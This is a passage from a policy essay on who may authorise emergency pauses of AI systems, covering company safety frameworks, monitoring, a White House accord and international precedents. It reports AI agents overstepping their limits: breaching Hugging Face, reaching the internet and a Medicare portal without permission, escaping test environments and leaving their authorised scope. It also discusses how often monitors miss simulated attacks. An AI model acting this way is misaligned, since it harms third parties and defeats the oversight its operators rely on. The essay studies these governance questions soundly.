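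Similar changes have occurred in Europe. *EU Crises and Emergencies* (Bellenghi, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants described a "temporal paradox", in which governments adopt measures because they are urgent and then keep them almost permanently. One speaker gave the example of the EU's borrowing to pay for recovery from COVID-19, which could become a normal way to fund EU spending even though the political case for it rested on an emergency.

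Permanent regulation can be justified. The recovery fund and the export controls both had a practical purpose, and an AI model may need a licence for as long as it exists. But democratic legitimacy is a problem if nobody ever votes on the permanent version. Rising majorities can help because they apply to the emergency order and not to ordinary laws. A minority large enough to end the order could not use the same rule to block a statute that set safety conditions for every model with the same abilities. An official whose order would soon need 80 percent of the vote to continue would have a strong reason to ask for that statute early. On Ackerman's calendar, an order issued in June would first need 80 percent in December, which gives Congress six months to write the statute.

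## Rules that AI companies set for themselves

Until Congress writes such a statute, the company that runs the system will usually make the first decision in an AI emergency. Its staff hold the logs, so they can see what a model did before any official hears of it. They also control the servers and need no warrant to stop their own software. Authorisation can take just a phone call to a manager, or no time if the manager has given permission in advance.

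A company can have all these advantages and still respond badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the extent of the problem. They had the affected service rebuilt, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but the people who decided to restart them apparently never received the warning that should have prevented the restart.

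### What a frontier safety policy authorises

A frontier safety policy is a company's published statement of the safeguards, including pauses, that particular model capabilities or events require. Like pre-authorisation in law, it specifies a threshold, a required measure, a named decision-maker and a route for escalation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. It sets High and Critical thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If taken literally, this rule would let OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards on paper, although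 the framework separately requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of such a model.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. If a danger develops quickly, the group can use a fast track, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. Rossiter would object to leaving all these decisions to one executive.

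All these thresholds measure what a model can do. None covers an event like the July breach, and the framework has no separate list of events that require a halt. The 2025 version also gave safety drills a lower priority, favouring continuous attacks on the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. These attacks test the software but give managers no practice in making decisions under pressure.

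### An emergency stop within the hour

After July, OpenAI added a rule based on events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine a model's reasoning and actions and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

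This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The false-alarm arithmetic supports that choice because mistakenly pausing one internal run is far less disruptive than mistakenly shutting down a public service. If both time limits hold, harm that doubles every two days grows by about 1.5 percent before the pause. Over the eleven days that OpenAI needed in July, harm growing at that rate would have increased about 45-fold.

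The process also pre-authorises action inside the company, since engineers can act without first persuading an executive. OpenAI says its revised incident plan has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it doesn't identify either. Its long-term goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would make the process a circuit-breaker. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company under commercial pressure would have a reason to monitor less.

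These rules don't help if the monitors miss the danger. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with the July behaviour in mind, which made the test easier to pass. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run.

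### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped work several times in 2026. Few of those steps followed from a rule that anyone outside could have read beforehand.

| Company and date | Step | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Anthropic cites none |
| OpenAI, July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | No, managers decided |
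| Anthropic, summer | Paused outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Anthropic cites none |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Paused work on its Astra model that fell short of new security requirements | Partly |
| OpenAI, August | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | Partly, at most |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | No, managers decided |
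| OpenAI, late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers applied an internal standard |

The 7 August pause came closest to following a written rule. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the framework's wording calls for a halt to development, and OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet formally placed Astra at Critical and was already tightening its controls.

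OpenAI made that formal finding on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, and in the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore made the finding that should have triggered a halt at the same time as it found that a halt was no longer needed. This may have been the right outcome, since OpenAI had spent weeks on the safeguards, but nobody outside the company had to agree with either finding.

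The two-week pause in August affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the company's first pause in development over safety, and notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level. But no published rule set how long the pause should last or which models it should cover.

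The September suspension was purely a management decision. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. The new emergency process might have required staff to stop that run, but not all the others. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without live internet access in frontier training. Press reports on the announcement recalled that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company making such a change alone. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

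The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that models must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It is unclear how much of that process existed in September, and either way, outsiders cannot check what standard the model failed.

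Anthropic paused some of its work after three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It presents these steps as choices of safety over speed, and cites no clause of the company's safety policy as requiring them. Before the evaluations resumed, Anthropic installed an automatic cut-off that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

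Managers at both companies were evidently willing to accept delays, which is to their credit. Their willingness is weaker evidence for safety policies, because managers could also choose not to pause.

### Whether the rules bind

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how a company can interpret its own rule. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a February complaint that OpenAI had released the model, the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

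Those words appear in the framework, but only in its description of the risk. The list of required safeguards beside that description contains no such condition, though it limits the duty to "large-scale internal deployment". Both readings are arguable. In a legal dispute a judge would choose between them, but here OpenAI made the choice itself. By July the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked independently for days, so OpenAI would find it harder to give the same answer for them.

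*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, makes a more basic criticism. It finds the new structure more sensible but argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguards sections do not say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI can also change the text. The framework promised a further update before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, after Astra had come close to that threshold. New evidence is a good reason to revise a rule, but OpenAI was also about to release the product that this one governed.

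Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

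One objection to Anthropic's argument is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. Both companies paused some work within six months, so Transformer's headline about the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", proved too strong. But those pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and the old pledge would have mattered most for a halt long enough to lose the lead.

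OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, but the announcement would at least let critics learn of the change and object to it.

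Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want common rules. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require a company to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models crossed a set threshold. OpenAI complained that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

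The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A rival accused of exceeding a threshold could dispute the measurement.

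### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor tests both, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the problems are fixed.

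The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, supervising agency or standards for the audits, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

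Such checks might have helped in July. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not the evaluations from which the agents escaped. An internal team or auditor who asked what the monitoring left out could have found that gap without knowing anything about the attack. But the accord offers little in an emergency, because it does not specify what event requires a pause, gives nobody outside the company the power to order one, and sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board.

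The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force was created on 4 October and is expected to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

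That investigation could matter more than the accord. If a company advertises a safeguard and does not apply it, the commission might treat the promise as deceptive, which would make parts of a voluntary policy enforceable. But a case would come long after the emergency, and companies might respond by promising less.

### The public's missing consent

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A legislature might have chosen a lower figure, or a different one for attacks on hospitals, but none was consulted. The people who bear the risk did not write or approve the threshold, and they cannot enforce it. Hugging Face was not even OpenAI's customer in the tests that led to the breach.

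The companies' best argument for setting their own emergency rules is that they know the systems, can act within the hour and own what they are stopping. This argument is convincing when the decision is to stop something. A company that pauses its own training run imposes almost nothing on outsiders, so it needs no more public consent than a factory that halts a faulty machine. Stopping a service that hospitals depend on is harder to justify, but customers can at least negotiate for notice and a backup.

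The argument is much weaker when a company decides to continue. Owning its agents did not entitle OpenAI to expose other companies to them, and being able to act quickly was no reason to restart the July tests without outside advice. If a company reliably understood its own models, that would be a good reason to defer to it, but Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its summer incidents. Altman and Brockman themselves argue that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A sensible division would let companies stop their systems freely and give the public more say over when they may continue.

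California's law already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce rules that engineers wrote, but a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Companies can also amend their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and a justification. Legally requiring companies to keep their promises may encourage them to make vague ones, much as Ortega's scheme might lead them to claim as little as possible.

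Companies may also keep their strictest promises outside the document they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. It describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A legislature could write a few core commitments into law, such as who must approve a restart after a dangerous event, and leave the technical tests to the companies.

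Outside evaluators address the knowledge problem more directly. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

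The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Evaluators who see only what each project needs might have missed the warning from late May. They also cannot stop a run. A modest improvement would be to let them take urgent concerns straight to the board committee or a government agency, and to require a written answer before the company restarts anything.

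Governments could require AI companies to report every quarter how many of their most serious alerts led to a pause, how many their staff dismissed, and how many of the dismissed ones later proved real. Attackers would learn little from these totals, and voters could judge whether the emergency stop worked. The figures might embarrass companies. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms and left those environments in use longer than they should have.

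## Emergencies that cross borders

Published figures on ignored alerts would help voters judge the companies in their own country, but those companies' models can also harm people elsewhere. When an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal in June 2026, Australia's elected officials could not easily have ordered the American company to stop it. The order against Fable 5 also took a service away from customers around the world who could not vote in the United States.

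Pre-authorisation depends on a legislature that can consent on behalf of everyone the decision will bind. No such legislature exists between states, so each government has to consent separately, usually by signing and ratifying a treaty. That can be fairly quick after a disaster. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force by late October. But six months is very slow compared with an attack that peaks over a weekend. The convention also only requires governments to warn one another, and doesn't let anyone shut down a foreign reactor.

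### Two mandates

Better democracy at home would not necessarily solve this problem. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the euro crisis, in which governments negotiated emergency loans to Greece in return for spending cuts. Koenig-Archibugi argues that, contrary to a common criticism, most of these governments listened fairly closely to their own voters, but not to voters in other countries. When Greece's finance minister said he had a democratic mandate to oppose the cuts, his German counterpart replied, "It is my mandate against yours." In early 2012, Germans opposed bailout payments by 61 to 28 percent.

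Koenig-Archibugi also used polls to ask what might have happened if all EU citizens had formed one electorate. The most popular package would have combined loans with extra public spending, but would not have won an absolute majority. Two other contributors, Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White, reply that matching opinion polls is a thin kind of democracy, and that Greece was in effect under foreign emergency rule.

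A similar conflict could arise over AI. An American president who refused to suspend a model attacking European hospitals might be faithfully representing American businesses and voters who relied on it. Making the president more accountable to those voters could increase the chance of a refusal.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 report for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding rules in ordinary times. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty, and China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might break the deadlock, and recommend preparing for one.

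The first proposal is an "off-the-shelf" agreement. States would settle its scope and main obligations in advance and draft it in modules, so that they could later choose the parts that suited the crisis. The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before other governments were willing to adopt it.

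Chatham House would make drafting easier by leaving the hardest questions until later, including enforcement, who bears the costs and how much sovereignty states must give up. Governments would be arguing about those questions if one wanted another to shut down a model. Even the Kigali Amendment did not take effect until 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. An unsigned treaty, like a drafted bill, saves writing time, but nobody has consented to it.

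The second proposal, agreed "red lines", is closer to pre-authorisation. If an event crossed a red line, an international organisation could activate a protocol without waiting for a new treaty. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to share information about the threat. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

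Authorising action in advance could work for warnings and meetings, which existing organisations already have authority to arrange. It would not give a UN office the power to switch off a datacentre in Texas. Somebody must also decide whether an event has crossed the agreed threshold. The developer or its home government will often hold the best evidence, and both may have reasons to deny that it has.

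Chatham House also wants AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to have formal roles in a crisis. Many already have agreements with developers. Their international network could host rapid-response teams, at first among allies that trust one another with intelligence. These teams could shorten assessment, which no legal power can do. But their authority would rest on expertise, and a team of American allies might not persuade China that an American model was harmless.

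The report's domestic proposal is the most practical. Each country would pass a law granting emergency powers that take effect automatically when a predefined trigger is met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system and open international channels, subject to transparency rules and limits enforced by judges. Unlike a circuit-breaker, the trigger would only make the powers available, and a person would still decide whether to use them. A false alarm would do little harm unless an official acted on it.

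Each legislature could consent for its own territory without waiting for the others, but its orders would be hard to enforce abroad. The British government's proposed clause on AI incidents may be an attempt to overcome this limit, if the clause does reach foreign firms.

### What three earlier crises support

Chatham House bases these recommendations on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that the financial response succeeded because the crisis harmed all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act.

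On 8 October 2008, six central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, cut interest rates together. Each used a standing power under its own law, so they could coordinate without a treaty. The joint cut is the best evidence for the second and fourth conditions, and probably the closest precedent for a fast cross-border decision with prior consent in every country involved.

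The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because each central bank cut rates to help its own economy, whereas a shutdown may hurt one country's company to protect another country's hospitals. Chatham House recognises this difficulty when it says that shared harm makes cooperation easier. It also criticises how the rules were written after the financial crisis. Although the response was fast, it lacked proper consent because many poorer countries had little influence over rules they then had to live with.

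WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It disrupted many hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the program from spreading. He didn't need authorisation, and neither did the hospitals that shut down their own systems because central advice had not arrived early enough.

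The case supports hiring technical experts and letting them talk to one another across borders, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an official with emergency powers would have helped. Chatham House also finds that little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

COVID-19 is the report's example of failure, although two of the conditions for success seemed to be present. The disease threatened every major power, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had existed since 1948. Chatham House attributes the failure to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers and existing weakness, and to governments' fights over the origin of the virus and who was to blame. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to show which conditions mattered. The report also judges success largely by the institutions and rules that followed a crisis.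 Good rules can follow a response that was slow or that nobody had agreed to, so this measure doesn't show whether preparation made emergency decisions faster or more legitimate.

### The WHO's declaration of January 2020

The WHO has a pre-authorised emergency procedure, and the pandemic tested it. Under the International Health Regulations, which bound 196 countries in 2020, the WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The trigger is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The director-general must consult the affected country and take advice from a committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision, which no government can veto.

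The committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January and advised him to declare one, which he did the same day. Over that week the number of confirmed cases worldwide rose from under 600 to nearly 8,000, although some of the increase came from more testing.

The declaration allowed Tedros to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. He could not force China to admit investigators or any government to test its population. The WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but the next day the United States announced it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. A government that goes beyond the WHO's advice is supposed to give its reasons, but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

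In 2021 an independent panel reviewing the response concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. It also called February 2020 a "lost month", because many countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. The procedure therefore delayed the declaration by about a week, and governments then delayed acting for several more. An earlier declaration might have helped, but the same governments might have waited after that one too.

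In June 2024 member states amended the Regulations. The changes added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. The recommendations remained non-binding. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not objected by the deadline. The United States objected in July 2025.

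Treating silence as consent can speed up a treaty, and an AI agreement could use the same method. But it lets a government accept new obligations without a parliamentary vote, so greater speed again means less democratic input.

The states also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, in which Chatham House finds critical guidance either missing or non-binding. Even after COVID-19 had killed more than seven million people by official counts, governments refused to let an international official give them orders. They seem unlikely to give such an official more power over AI, at least before a comparable disaster.

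### Powers that outlast the emergency

International bodies have sometimes taken new powers without waiting for permission. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO warned travellers away from Toronto and several other places, although its rules gave it no clear authority to do so. Two years later its members approved new Regulations that gave the director-general a formal emergency role. This resembles the after-the-fact approval that Gross recommends, except that it came from governments rather than the public.

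Heupel and colleagues describe a more contentious case. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council began requiring every member state to change its domestic laws, instead of only responding to particular threats. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Many governments objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature, but most soon dropped the objection.

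Monika Heupel attributes this partly to how the committee in charge worked. It associated itself with respected organisations, used the kind of progress reports that governments already wrote for other UN bodies, and did not punish states that ignored the resolution. She adds that acceptance had limits, because the Council has passed only two other resolutions of this type, apart from follow-ups. A power acquired this way is hard to take back, since any of the five permanent members can veto its repeal.

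Writing the powers down beforehand might prevent this. Another contributor, Markus Patberg, considers a democratically adopted emergency constitution for the EU that would set out who may activate emergency powers and what limits apply. He sees its appeal but doubts it would work. Judges are reluctant to overrule officials during a crisis, and the EU's top court largely deferred to the European Central Bank during the euro crisis. Governments also used that crisis to create permanent institutions, which no list of temporary measures could have authorised. Kreuder-Sonnen and White answer that a well-designed constitution would address both problems by strengthening the courts and restricting new institutions.

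An AI agreement could set a time limit fairly simply. For example, it could let a joint response team work for 30 days and require every participating legislature to approve any extension. The limit would not make judges more willing to intervene, but they could enforce it without second-guessing the experts.

### Experts in a hurry

Most of these plans rely on expert advice, and the need for speed may change that advice. *Time frames* (Eijking, 2026) examines the rapid-response mechanisms that many international organisations have adopted since the 1990s, focusing on the WHO and the World Food Programme. These mechanisms move authority from individual experts to standard procedures and data systems. They favour large, uniform datasets over argument between specialists, and recruit experts from the organisation's own pool rather than from outside.

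Each change saves time, but also removes somebody who might have objected. Eijking warns that the result may be overconfidence, though the article is mainly conceptual and, by Eijking's own description, speculative, so it doesn't establish that hurried experts make more mistakes. The WHO committee's disagreement on 22 and 23 January delayed the declaration by a week. A standing team with one dataset might have been quicker, but on another occasion the same disagreement might have prevented a false alarm.

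This problem would be severe for AI rapid-response teams, because few people can interpret a frontier model's records and many of them work for its developer. A team could send its main finding to the decision-maker at once, with any dissent attached, so that disagreement did not delay the warning. It could also reserve a place for a specialist from outside the institutes, and neither step would take much time.

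### China's emergency system

China's government does not get its authority from competitive elections, so it can act without worrying about losing the next vote. It relies much more on what Scharpf called output legitimacy, which comes from governing effectively. If democratic consent is what slows emergency decisions, China should be faster.

China has included AI in its emergency planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases. Officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for warning signs, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee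 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asked companies to monitor their services continuously, act quickly and review their own performance afterwards.

China also prepares in advance, but with much less public consent than a democratic legislature could give. The guidelines are not binding, and the rules that are binding deal mostly with content and ordinary security. They require providers of many public AI services to register those services and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophe underdeveloped and recommend making frontier safety policies compulsory.

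The clearest test so far came in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

Zhang and colleagues say the regulators moved swiftly, but that is hard to compare with the few hours the US Commerce Department needed to get Fable 5 taken offline. The restrictions, like President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products in federal agencies, applied to organisations the state already controlled, so they don't show how quickly Beijing could stop a private developer that wanted to continue.

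In China's early response to COVID-19, authorisation was very fast once the leadership had decided, but officials who punished warnings had probably slowed detection and assessment. On 23 January 2020 the authorities closed Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, with only a few hours' notice. Three weeks earlier, police there had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. Li's treatment might discourage an engineer at a Chinese AI company from reporting bad news.

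Democracies can also act quickly if they have suitable laws. Astrid Séville, in the collection by Heupel and colleagues, notes that Germany handled the pandemic mostly under an existing statute on infectious diseases, while courts reviewed the restrictions and sometimes struck them down. China may well authorise drastic measures faster, but nobody has yet shown that its whole response to an AI emergency would be faster.

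### How ready 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. It compares AI preparations in 24 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, India and Brazil, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and does not rank them. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the project, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions.

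| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40 percent |
| Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controls on deployment, including suspension | 5 of 24 |

Governments are thus much better at watching for danger than at telling one another about it. The figure for emergency response may also overstate how prepared countries are, because a country can qualify without ever having held an exercise. It needs only an emergency plan that covers AI, a procedure for coordinating its agencies and one incident handled since 2024. But the researchers counted only arrangements for which they found public evidence, so they would have missed any exercises held in secret.

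The assessment also didn't measure how long any government takes to act, so it can't settle whether China is faster. It does suggest that joint exercises would be a useful place to start. The World Internet Conference points to Polaris II, an exercise in April 2026 in which the WHO had several countries rehearse their response to a major disease outbreak. A similar exercise for AI emergencies could show whether a warning from one country reaches an official in another who has the power to act on it, without requiring any country to give up sovereignty.

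### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have taken a first step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November.

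Chatham House had recommended emergency back-channels of this kind, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That line opened in August 1963, about ten weeks after the two governments agreed to set it up. To be as useful, the AI channel would need officials on duty at all hours, a shared idea of what counts as an incident, and regular tests.

A communication channel cannot authorise anything, which is probably why two rivals could agree to one. It would help them detect and assess emergencies. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could call Beijing to explain that the intruder was a runaway test rather than an American attack. Washington would then have to stop the agent under its own laws. It would also have to know that the agent was American, and in July OpenAI itself did not work that out until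 a week after the attack had peaked.
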